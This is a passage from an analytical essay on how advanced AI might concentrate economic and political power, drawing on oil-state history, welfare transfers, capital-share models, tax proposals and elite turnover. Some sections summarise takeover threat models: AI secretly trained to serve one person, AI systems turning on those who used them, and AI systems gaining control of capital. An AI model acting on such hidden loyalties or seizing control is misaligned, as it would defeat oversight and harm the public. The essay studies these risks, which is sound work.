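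Eibl and Hertog's study supports the claim that fear can make rulers spend money on people they don't need. It doesn't show that oil rulers without such fears treat their people worse than other rulers do, because its method couldn't test that.

Oman's history also counts against one of Drago and Laine's objections to relying on revolt, that a ruler who makes concessions out of fear can return to repression once the danger has passed. The country's left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government still provides generous public services. This is surprising if only the vote makes such concessions last, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise. Eibl and Hertog point out that taking away a benefit gives people a shared grievance to organise around, so even a secure ruler may prefer to keep it.

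In Cordella and Onder's analysis (*Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, 2020), sharing a large part of the oil money can prevent violence but sharing a small part can trigger it, and payments made directly to people prevent it best. A ruler who feared violence but wanted to spend as little as possible could therefore make it more likely.

### Whether people could still revolt

Qaboos had to worry about revolt because nobody could be certain the army would win. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove much of that uncertainty, based partly on *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025).

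Bullock and colleagues borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from a later book by Acemoglu and Robinson. A free society needs a state strong enough to keep order and provide services, and a population strong enough to restrain that state. A state that becomes too strong is a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses society, while one that becomes too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that can't protect anyone. Mass employment in factories helped keep some countries in the corridor because it made large protests easier to organise and harder to put down.

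AI could push a country towards despotism by making it much cheaper to watch people and enforce rules. Police now mostly look through camera footage after someone reports a crime, but an AI system could analyse every camera all the time and combine the footage with payments and messages to predict what people will do next. Governments could then enforce laws they now mostly ignore. In 2022, American regulators made Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers regularly do. With enough automated monitoring, the police could treat every driver that strictly, which few people would want.

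Drago and Laine conclude that rulers with such systems could spot nearly all major threats to their power, and that cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI would also weaken the restraint that comes from relying on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, as German sailors and soldiers did in 1918, and may not protect a government that mistreats the groups they come from. Surveillance would therefore make it harder for a few organisers to find one another and start a revolt, and any revolt that did start would be less likely to succeed against machines, which wouldn't change sides.

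Bullock and colleagues also take the opposite danger seriously. Opponents of a government could use AI to coordinate, create false identities and hide money. Billions of AI agents acting for ordinary users might produce more activity than officials could follow. Information is also useful to a government only if officials act on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a case in which an AI model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. A secret police force would probably be more motivated than a tax office, but it could have similar problems.

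Revolt is therefore likely to become harder, though not necessarily impossible. Watching people is much easier to automate than arresting them. For a long time, a government might be able to see nearly everything but still need people to drive police vans and guard prisons. Crowds would have less leverage during that period, and security staff could have more.

If machines eventually did all that work reliably, Oman would be a much less reassuring example. On Eibl and Hertog's theory, a ruler who could defeat any rebellion at no risk would have little reason to build 65 schools in three years. He would also worry less about giving opponents a shared grievance, since they could no longer do much about it. Qaboos might have built some of the schools anyway, since he was privately complaining about his father's indifference to the people in 1966, four years before the coup. But whether the people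 were provided for would then have depended on which member of the family held power.

### Norway and the power of votes

Norway's government shares the country's oil wealth with the public, though no rebellion forced it to. The state invests the oil money in a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway also ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

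Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905. It had capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a press that scrutinized the government. If a government had stolen or wasted the oil money, Norwegians would probably have found out and could have voted it out. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti suggests that Norway's success was more than luck. Most of the countries it examined became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic didn't.

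That is encouraging for the democracies where companies are now developing AI. Drago and Laine respond that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that 2024 was the nineteenth year in a row in which freedom declined worldwide. The comparison is also limited because oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and most Norwegian adults have jobs. Norway shows that voters can control a large income from a resource while the country still needs their work, but there is no example yet of a country where voters have no power except their votes.

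### People who already live without working

Some groups in rich countries come closer to the position of people whose work rulers do not need. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour employers don't value highly, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly.

The most serious objection to the intelligence curse is that states spend a great deal on retired people. Retired people can't threaten to strike, and few of them could take part in an armed revolt. A government that pays for an 85-year-old's hip replacement won't get the money back in tax. If states invested in people only for economic returns or from fear of violence, they would stop when people retired. Old people are numerous and they vote, which may be enough to explain the spending and why politicians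 who suggest cutting it often regret it. But severely disabled people also receive support, though they are a much smaller group and many can't campaign for themselves. Other voters must be willing to pay for it, out of sympathy, a sense of fairness or the knowledge that they could become disabled themselves.

Trammell and Ho also explain how such transfers could continue even if a few people owned all the productive machines. For example, ten owners might each earn 100 and owe 10 in tax, which supports everybody else. An owner who refused to pay would save 10, but a court would fine them 30. The other nine would keep funding the court because it would fine them too if they stopped. Each owner therefore has a selfish reason to keep paying, even though none of them needs the recipients' work or fears them.

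People can even find it easier to get help when their work isn't needed. This may have happened when Congress dropped Nixon's family plan but guaranteed an income to the old, blind and disabled. Southern employers worried that the family plan would tempt workers away, but they would have had no reason to worry if machines had done the work.

The usual reply is that these transfers depend on institutions that workers built when they were powerful. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that advanced economies created welfare states to prevent socialist revolutions. If elites no longer needed workers, Carvalho expects they would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and none to support a universal basic income. Trammell and Ho think the worry may be too fatalistic but take it seriously. Industry brought workers together in cities and gave employers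 a reason to want them literate, which made it easier for workers to organise strikes and demand the vote. If those conditions disappeared, democracy might eventually disappear too. In the example of the ten owners, no court could stop them if all ten agreed to abolish the tax.

Pensions are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they are partly a bargain with people who are still working. Today's workers pay for pensions and expect to receive their own later, so a government that stopped paying pensions would alarm the people whose taxes it needs as well as anger the old. Support for people disabled from birth is a better test because it isn't a reward for past work. But those people are a minority, and supporting them costs far less than supporting nearly everyone would.

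Still, the origins of an institution don't determine how long it lasts. Oman kept its public services long after the rebels had gone, and high taxes on the rich lasted for decades after the world wars before governments cut them. In a democracy where most people lived on transfers, a party that wanted to abolish them would have to persuade most voters to give up their own income. It could succeed only by dividing the recipients or by making their votes count for less. The danger in democracies therefore depends more on whether elections would still control what the government does than on whether elites would like to stop paying.

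### Neglect that nobody intends

Elections could lose that control without anyone attacking them. Drago and Laine mostly describe powerful actors who respond to incentives and stop investing in people. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone intending harm or deciding to neglect people, even if the AI systems do exactly what their users ask.

They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems need people in order to function, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A country that let its whole population starve would have no workers, taxpayers or soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, this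 dependence weakens, and so do the deliberate forms of control. People without jobs can't strike, and if they have little income, they have little influence as consumers.

Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide. Governments have a similar reason to automate their armies and offices, since a rival state might do it first. A manager or minister who resists may lose the post to someone who doesn't.

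Suppose a government uses AI to decide claims for disability benefit because it is quicker and more accurate than officials. As the officials retire, the government doesn't replace them. Ministers then ask AI to improve the rules, which soon run to thousands of pages. Claimants can still appeal, but the appeal panel needs another AI system to explain the original decision. Each change may have made the service better, and nobody wanted to harm disabled people. But if the rules later treat them badly, few people will understand why or know how to fix the rules. Voters could elect a new minister, but the minister would have to ask the same systems for advice.

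Culture could drift in a similar way. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to die out. If AI systems produced and spread much of what people read and watched, a harmful ideology could survive even if it ruined the people who believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to correct the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, could make the state harder to control. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation. If it became their main source of income, it would gain economic leverage over them, as the city did over the tram drivers it paid to stay at home.

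This claim is broader than Drago and Laine's intelligence curse, in which the people who control AI keep most of the gains, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues argue that executives and ministers could also lose control, while keeping their titles and perhaps their money. Rich and poor would then have a common interest in preventing this loss of control, though the rich might not notice it until late.

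The evidence for gradual disempowerment is thin. Oil states show that governments can become less responsive when they need less from their people, but no country has handed its economy, administration and culture to machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. A gradual process would give people time to notice, and the first governments to lose control of a benefits system might frighten others into keeping more human officials. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making resistance harder each year.

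That reply is more convincing if a few companies own the AI systems than if ownership is widespread, so some people who worry about dependence on the state would prefer to give citizens shares in the systems as well as a regular payment.

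## Who would own the machines, and what ownership would give them

In rich countries, the owners of capital have historically received 20% to 40% of all income, and workers most of the rest. Capital here means everything productive apart from labour, from a barber's scissors to a power station. If machines could do all the work, nearly all income would go to their owners. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when this happened, or to their heirs, unless governments taxed capital heavily.

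Trammell and Patel take the argument from the French economist Thomas Piketty. In a 2013 book, Piketty argued that inequality keeps growing until a war or some other shock interrupts it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because machines have so far needed workers and may stop needing them.

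### When more machines raise wages

As long as machines need workers, owners who accumulate machines lower the return on each one and raise wages. A bakery with four bakers and four ovens, for example, gains little from a fifth oven, but once it has five ovens it would pay well for another baker. The owners may even earn less in total. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of a desert's few oases, who dig new wells until water is so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits.

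Labour and capital are gross complements if capital's share of income falls as capital becomes more abundant, and gross substitutes if its share rises. A standard formula in economics covers both cases:

Income = 100 × (0.3 × K^ρ + 0.7 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The amounts of capital (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, so income starts at 100, of which owners get 30. ρ measures how easily machines replace workers. Machines and workers are complements when ρ is below 0 and substitutes when it is between 0 and 1. At 1, a machine can fully replace a worker. Suppose capital grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same.

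| How well machines replace workers | Total income | Owners' income | Workers' income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 137 | 6 | 131 | 4% |
| Fairly well (ρ = 0.5) | 272 | 156 | 115 | 58% |
| Completely (ρ = 1) | 370 | 300 | 70 | 81% |

In the first case, owners have ten times as many machines but earn less than a fifth of what they did before. In the last case, wages don't change, all the growth goes to owners, and their share would approach 100% if they kept accumulating.

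Wages can also fall if machines become cheaper or better, because the workers they compete with have to accept lower pay. The table shows only the effect of adding more machines of the same kind. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy with three kinds of worker. The wages of people AI can replace, such as translators and routine coders, fall with the price of AI even as total output grows. The wages of teachers, nurses and others whom AI helps but can't replace rise in line with output. The engineers who build AI do better still.

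There is good evidence that capital and labour have been complements until now. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that inventors mostly try to save labour. If machines could easily replace workers, inventors would concentrate on improving the machines instead. In a firm with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same jobs, a 1% improvement in the robots would be worth ten times as much as a 1% improvement in the workers. Piketty's main evidence for the opposite view was that the capital share of income dipped in Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century, when they had relatively little capital. If capital and labour were complements, the share should have risen. But both governments regulated capital unusually tightly at the time, and the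 economist Matthew Rognlie has argued that the puzzle disappears if one excludes housing and properly accounts for wear and changing prices.

The future is harder to judge, because people may still want some things from other people. Suppose a household spends £100 a week on goods made by machines and £100 on care, teaching and live music provided by people. If the goods become 90% cheaper and the household buys three times as many, it spends £30 on them. If it then spends the £70 saved on human services, the share of its budget going to those services rises from 50% to 85%. Wages in those jobs would rise, and so would the labour share.

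Trammell and Patel agree that the labour share could rise as long as people remain necessary for something important. But they argue that it could still fall without machines taking every job, if each job had a machine-made alternative close enough that customers didn't shift their spending to the human version as the machine version became plentiful. Recorded music, for example, has not ended concerts, but it has replaced the band at most parties. No one knows how many human services would keep their price. That would also depend on who had money to spend, since a few thousand very rich customers would employ only a limited number of violinists.

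### The record low in the American labour share

American workers' pay and benefits came to 52.7% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share was 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). On a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all domestic income in the same quarter. This puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

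Workers' pay can rise even as their share falls. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation, output per hour rose 2.4%, and profits grew much faster than pay.

The fall in labor's share of US national income started too early to blame on AI. The share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to drop in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Economists at the New York Fed (2026) found that the drop since the pandemic had followed a similar course to earlier ones.

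The economist Joel Prakken argued in 2026 that labour's share of income, measured correctly, had not declined since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Import duties count towards the value of what businesses produce but go to the government, not to workers or owners. The measured labour share therefore fell when the United States raised its duties sharply, even where employers and workers divided the remaining income as before.

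Returns on capital would be a more informative test of Trammell and Patel's forecast than labour's share of income. If the number of robots and data centres grew many times faster than the workforce, and each new one still earned as much as the last, falling returns would no longer limit inequality as they once did. Even an undisputed fall in labour's share could have another cause, because companies that face little competition can raise prices and profits without replacing anyone. A steady share could also precede the change Trammell and Patel forecast. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which labour keeps a large share of income as long as AI is a tool that people use, and loses it only once AI can perform every essential task alone.

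### Who owns capital now

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It equals half the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by the average amount per person. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before taxes and benefits, so the average gap between two Americans' incomes is 84% of the average income. For wealth they give 0.75, so the average gap is 150% of average wealth. Their original wealth figure was 0.83, but they corrected it in January 2026 after the report behind it disappeared from the web.

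Shares in companies are even more concentrated. The wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by American households, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. Those figures alone imply a Gini coefficient of 0.90, and the true one must be higher because holdings also vary widely within each group. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. About a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

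If wages disappeared and everyone held the same mixture of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth, and the American Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest recorded figure for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to be worse than 0.75, because people don't hold the same mix of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house in Kansas City would contribute nothing to making chips or robots. Much of a city home's value comes from being near other people, which would matter less. Company shares would gain most, and shares in young AI companies probably most of all. They suggest income inequality might settle at 0.95, even if everybody then saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return.

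Household wealth figures usually leave out claims to a state pension, so they somewhat understate what people would have to live on without work. But a state pension is a government promise, and its value would depend on whether the government kept funding it.

### How equal fortunes drift apart

Suppose a saver and a spender each own £1 million, which earns 10% a year. The saver reinvests 80% of the return, so the saver's fortune grows by 8% a year. The spender reinvests half, so the spender's fortune grows by 5%. After 50 years the saver has about £46.9 million and the spender about £11.5 million. At the start the saver lives on £20,000 a year and the spender on £50,000, but after about 33 years the saver is also spending more. After a century the saver's fortune is nearly 17 times the size of the spender's.

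This does not require the rich to be unusually thrifty, because whoever saves most ends up among the richest, provided they had some capital to start with. The tendency is weaker in the present economy because accumulating capital lowers returns and raises wages, and because people can rebuild lost wealth from their earnings. Trammell and Patel point out that if an heir squandered a fortune after full automation, neither the heir nor the heir's children could probably ever recover it. They expect rich families to make more use of trusts that stop descendants from spending the money quickly.

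The example also assumes that the two owners earn the same return, which is generous to small savers. Large investors can afford better advice and can buy into companies that the public can't. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% now. When Trammell and Patel wrote, an ordinary American could not put pension savings directly into Elon Musk's company xAI, but the sultan of Oman could. AI might narrow the gap in returns by making it easier to pool small savings or to value a private company from outside, but Trammell and Patel doubt that it would close the gap.

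Income gaps between countries could widen in the same way. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers with little equipment and could import machines for them to use. If machines could run without workers, that advantage would disappear, and each country's income would depend mainly on the capital it already had. Minerals and farmland would help a few countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own much of those in developing countries.

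### Whether owners could hold on to their property

All of this assumes that the law will continue to protect property. A title deed has value because courts and police enforce it. Russia's landowners lost their estates by decree the day after the Bolsheviks took power in 1917. Automation would reduce owners' need for workers, but it could also make a government less dependent on owners. A president with a loyal robotic army could seize a data centre without shareholders' consent. Trammell and Patel mostly consider what would happen if property rights do survive.

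The owners might also lose control to the machines. In a comment on the essay, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that capital would probably end up belonging to AI systems. Rapid change creates new kinds of asset, and AI systems would understand them sooner and better than human investors, who couldn't protect themselves by buying a little of everything. Kulveit thinks humanity's share of capital would fall to roughly zero by default.

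Trammell and Patel assume that AI advisers would do the investing and that anyone with the same budget could buy the same quality of advice. This addresses the worry that cleverer investors would earn higher returns, but only if the advisers serve their clients. An owner who can't follow what an adviser does depends on it much as a child depends on a trustee, but without a court that can understand what it has done.

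### What a government could tax

Taxes could stop fortunes from becoming more unequal, and Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital. They think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to give them a reason to work. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances most heavily. People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves, so a tax on inheritance should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital.

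The taxes that governments rely on now would raise a shrinking share of output. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a share of output:

s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, a 10% cut in take-home pay makes people work about 5% less. With a labour share of 60%, a government could then raise up to 46% of output from wages. With a labour share of 10% it could raise 9.5%, and with 1% only 1%. Output might have grown enormously by then, so this revenue need not be smaller than today's, but it would be tiny compared with the owners' incomes.

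Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing spending first. A 25% tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on what they already own, because money from either source buys a fifth less whenever they spend it. Unlike a tax on investment returns, a spending tax doesn't penalise saving. If wages disappeared, it would work purely as a levy on existing wealth. In their model, a government could then set an extremely high rate, share the proceeds equally and give everyone nearly the same standard of living without slowing growth.

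No real government could raise a consumption tax that far, because people would evade it and make more things at home. Once the tax reaches its practical limit, they find that it makes sense to tax the returns on capital as well. They estimate that the United States could replace all its present taxes with a 37.5% tax on consumption. That rate would pay for the present government, but not for a country in which most people had no wages.

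Governments could also tax economic rents, meaning income above the minimum needed to get someone to produce something. A tax on land, for example, doesn't reduce the amount of land. The same applies to radio frequencies and, in principle, to monopoly profits, though it is hard to tell a monopoly profit from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded. Taxing natural resources alone would not raise enough, because they earn only about 5% of income.

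Taxing monopoly profits might raise more money, but perhaps not when displaced workers first needed it. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist's early profits are too small to compensate the workers AI replaces, so the government must also tax the well-paid people who build it. Later the profits grow large enough to cover the compensation alone. The model assumes that taxes don't change how many hours people work, so it understates the economic cost of taxing engineers.

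A tax on spending raises little if the owners hardly spend. Someone with £100 billion can reinvest nearly all the income from it, and an AI system that controlled its own capital might buy no consumer goods at all. Korinek and Lockwood treat this later stage as a problem of harvesting, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. In their simplest version, the best tax rate depends only on how impatient people are, and comes to about 4% of the machines' capital each year. If that capital grew from 100 to 120 in a year, people would receive 4.8 and 115.2 would remain. A different but reasonable assumption about people's preferences raises the rate to about 11%. The calculation also assumes that a government could still make whoever controlled the machines pay.

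Popular proposals to tax robots or computing power are mainly suited to this later stage. Earlier on, such taxes would discourage firms from investing, so Korinek and Lockwood would instead apply ordinary sales taxes when consumers buy AI services. Growiec and colleagues focus more on capital. They expect computing hardware and robots to become the scarce input that limits growth, and so to earn nearly all income. They conclude that only schemes that share out this income, such as universal basic capital or a universal basic income funded by capital taxes, can reduce inequality for long.

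But capital is easier to move than people. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. The investor leaves the existing factories where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital after most of a decade. At 100% a year, this takes less than a year. Today an investor who moves capital must also find skilled workers in the new place, but robots could work in a desert, at sea or in orbit.

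Governments have sometimes acted across borders. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on their American payments unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The United States lost little by making the threat, because tax havens have small economies. If capital alone produced growth, a haven that attracted enough of it might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. A tax on spending is less vulnerable to this, because people care a good deal about where they live.

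### Giving people income or giving them control

A tax on spending and a tax on capital might give most people the same standard of living, but they would distribute power differently. Under a tax on spending, an owner who lived modestly would pay little and keep deciding what the machines built and for whom, and perhaps whom they guarded. Trammell and Patel see spreading that power as the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy. If income were the only concern, they argue, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds.

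Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they give ordinary citizens. The table's last column adds what citizens could do if the money stopped.

| Scheme | Who directs the capital | Citizens' remedy if payments stop |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Appeal to the owners |
| Universal basic income | Private owners, subject to law and taxes | Elect a different government |
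| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | Elect a government that will use its shares differently |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, as shareholders | Vote as shareholders or go to court |
| Universal basic capital with switches | Citizens, directly | Turn the machines off |

A sovereign wealth fund can vote at company meetings and collect dividends wherever a company moves, whereas a government that relies on taxes loses some of its power over a company that leaves. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's pays for public services. Universal basic capital gives each citizen a portfolio directly, possibly with a rule against selling it. Trammell and Ho don't treat the order of these options as strict. A fund that votes 20% of a company's shares as a block may influence the company's managers more than 50 million citizens who own the same shares between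 them, most of whom never vote. Shares can also come without votes, which would make universal basic capital much like a cash payment.

The argument for control is largely that it gives owners leverage. If the city that bought driverless trams had given its 500 drivers the trams instead of a payment, a later council could not have cut their income just by changing its budget. It would have had to tax or seize the trams, and the drivers could have stopped the service in protest, as they could when they drove it. The most extreme scheme in the ranking would extend this to a whole economy. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment, with a device to direct it, shut it down or even destroy it, and could turn it off instead of going on strike.

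People who received cash could buy shares for themselves, so handing out capital instead needs a further justification. Trammell and Ho mention that many people might save too little because they are used to being able to support themselves by working, and that a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. Their most interesting reason is that one person's ownership may protect others. If a few people controlled most of the world's autonomous drones, everyone else would be in danger, including those who had saved. Spreading ownership would make them all safer, much as America's founders argued that widespread gun ownership also protected the owners' neighbours.

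Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some leverage without owning anything, because power can also come from being able to do damage. Advanced AI could give many more people that ability, for instance by making it easier to engineer a virus, and they hope societies could find a form of it strong enough to give people political influence but too weak to devastate the world. Kulveit replies, more convincingly, that a virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines, and that rulers who feared their population would have a reason to want a smaller one.

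Switches would at least let their holders threaten to stop the machines. But one angry citizen with a switch on a power station could hold a town to ransom, and a thief or a foreign government might steal thousands of switches at once. Requiring many owners to agree before anything stopped would reduce that risk, but it would also make a protest harder to organise. A switch also works only until somebody disconnects it, and the people who build and maintain the machines would be best placed to do that.

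## Whether today's elites would keep their place

Even if AI leaves a small group with most of the power, that group may not consist of people who are powerful now. Anyone who could disconnect a citizen's switch might also be able to ignore a shareholder's vote or a president's order. This is easy to miss because the claim that AI will concentrate power often appears together with the claim that today's elites will hold it. A billionaire or a cabinet minister should care a good deal about the difference between the two claims.

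After the Meiji Restoration, Japan's samurai lost their position as a class, although some individuals remained in the elite. As Carvalho points out, even the most skilled swordsmen were no match for conscripted peasants with rifles and artillery. The samurai soon lost their hereditary incomes and the right to wear swords in public. Many leading members of Japan's elite were former samurai, but they now held power as ministers and army officers.

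### If money could buy talent

Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, has argued that AI could keep today's rich at the top. At present, money buys factories and office blocks much more easily than it buys the work of the best people. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, when he had $4.7 billion. Elon Musk founded SpaceX two years later. The two companies now employ similar numbers of people, but SpaceX is far ahead.

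Laine gives several reasons why talent is hard to buy. A rich person who isn't a mathematician can't easily tell a brilliant mathematician from a confident one. Brilliant people are rare, and each can do only one job at a time. Many care more about their subject than their pay, and the best founders often don't want to be anyone's employee. Talented outsiders therefore have something the rich can't get elsewhere, and some become rich or powerful by selling it.

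AI workers would remove these obstacles. Once one AI researcher had proved useful, anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies. The copies would be cheap and would work on dull problems as readily as interesting ones. An investor who now looks for a promising founder could use AI systems to start several hundred companies and keep the ones that succeeded. Laine expects human achievement in the hard sciences to end fairly soon, which would remove another way for people to rise in society. Politics might stay open longer because most voters probably want humans in office. Even if everyone lived comfortably, children would mostly inherit their parents' social rank.

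The rocket companies are weaker evidence than they seem. SpaceX had outside investors and large development contracts, so it wasn't short of money. Rich incumbents also fail for reasons other than a lack of talent. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had its own chips and data centres, but OpenAI released ChatGPT first. A large company may hold back a product that could hurt its existing business, and it might hold back a workforce of AI systems for the same reason. Laine accepts that AI currently helps small new companies, because they can do more without hiring anyone.

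A bigger limitation is that the argument only concerns people trying to rise from below. Even if owners as a class were secure, many of today's owners could still lose their fortunes to one another or to a government. Some assets would also gain far more than others, so the owner of a power station that supplied data centres might prosper while an equally rich owner of office blocks lost nearly everything.

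### Lawyers with nothing to lose

Laine expects talented outsiders to lose their chance to rise in society. Peter Turchin, who looks for recurring patterns in the history of revolts and civil wars, expects them to fight back.

Turchin compares workers with horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. This caused no political trouble because horses have no social power. American men without degrees have done worse than other people. Their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s, and Turchin thinks that, without leaders or organisation, they could do little except vote for populists. He argues that a revolution needs "counter-elites", people with the skills and connections of an elite who turn against the government. They become common when a society trains more people for high positions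 than there are positions. Earlier machines mostly replaced manual workers, but AI would take away the positions that graduates had trained for.

Turchin worries most about lawyers. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers, and for Americans who aren't very rich, a law degree is the surest route to political office. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. During the 1990s the starting salaries of law graduates split into two groups. By 2020 about a quarter of reported salaries were around $190,000 and about half were around $60,000, with almost none in between. Many of the lower-paid graduates owed $160,000 or more for their degrees. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, which would leave many more graduates with, in his words, "nothing to lose but their crushing student loans".

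These figures are decent evidence that it has become harder to succeed as a lawyer, but much weaker evidence that a revolt is coming. Turchin writes that a surplus of highly educated young people was the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011, but the book he cites, by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, is about the early modern period and came out in 1991, two decades before the Arab Spring. A list of lawyers who led revolutions also leaves out the countries that trained many lawyers and stayed peaceful.

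One of Turchin's readers pointed out that Goldstone later thought he had understated the role of ideology in causing revolutions. Poor or frustrated people may only grumble unless they share a belief that their rulers are unjust and that a revolution would succeed. The same reader doubted that America had enough angry young people. Turchin agreed that the number of people at the most volatile age had peaked in the late 2010s, but thought that other causes mattered more. Another reader complained that the salary data were old. Turchin replied that the latest figures he had seen still showed two groups, and that the better-paid group was earning more but shrinking.

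Redundant lawyers would also have options short of revolution. Many legislators are lawyers, so the profession could try to keep its place through laws that reserve legal work for humans. Lawyers who did revolt would have a better chance of succeeding while soldiers and police officers were still human. Turchin expects the worst disruption within about a decade, when most soldiers and police probably still will be human, and this supports his argument. But even a successful revolt would put a new elite in office, and that elite would probably include many lawyers.

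### How a few could push out the rest

A handful of today's elites could also take power from the rest. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could make this much easier. Seizing power has always required soldiers and officials, and their ability to refuse has given countries some protection even when their constitutions were weak. AI systems that did their work and were loyal to one person or a small group would remove that protection.

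AI systems could be openly loyal to one person, for example if a head of state had military systems built to obey the head of state instead of the law. They could also be secretly loyal, if someone at an AI company trained them to serve that person's interests in a way that outsiders couldn't detect. Most people who count as powerful today would lose out, including generals, judges, legislators and the heads of rival companies.

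In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar was not very reassured by the argument that armies adopt new technology slowly because purchasing takes years and established suppliers resist change. Under the pressure of war, the Manhattan Project took only four or five years, and an army that had put off using AI might adopt it in a hurry, without much practice in checking it. A usurper also wouldn't need to automate the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a single battalion because the plotters convinced everyone else that they had already won.

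There are also reasons to think such a seizure of power is unlikely. 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, and that someone who captured one government would still be far from making all the world's important decisions. Some would-be plotters might also hold back because AI systems could pursue goals of their own and turn on the people who had used them to take power.

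### Concentration without a coup

In a scenario that Carvalho presents as a worst case rather than a forecast, a new elite replaces the old one through ordinary business and politics. Governments that want growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They then help to pay for data centres, protect the most advanced models from theft and favour a few leading companies. Government backing lets those companies raise money cheaply and buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and firms that use AI. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole" because it draws in more and more of the economy.

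Other companies could lose their profits without being taken over. Suppose an insurer spends £100 million a year on staff and replaces them with AI that costs £30 million a year. Its owners gain £70 million a year at first. Once the staff have gone, the AI company can raise its price to nearly £100 million, and the insurer still has no reason to rehire staff. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It arises only if the insurer can't switch to a comparable supplier, which would require the leading AI companies to collude or one of them to be far ahead.

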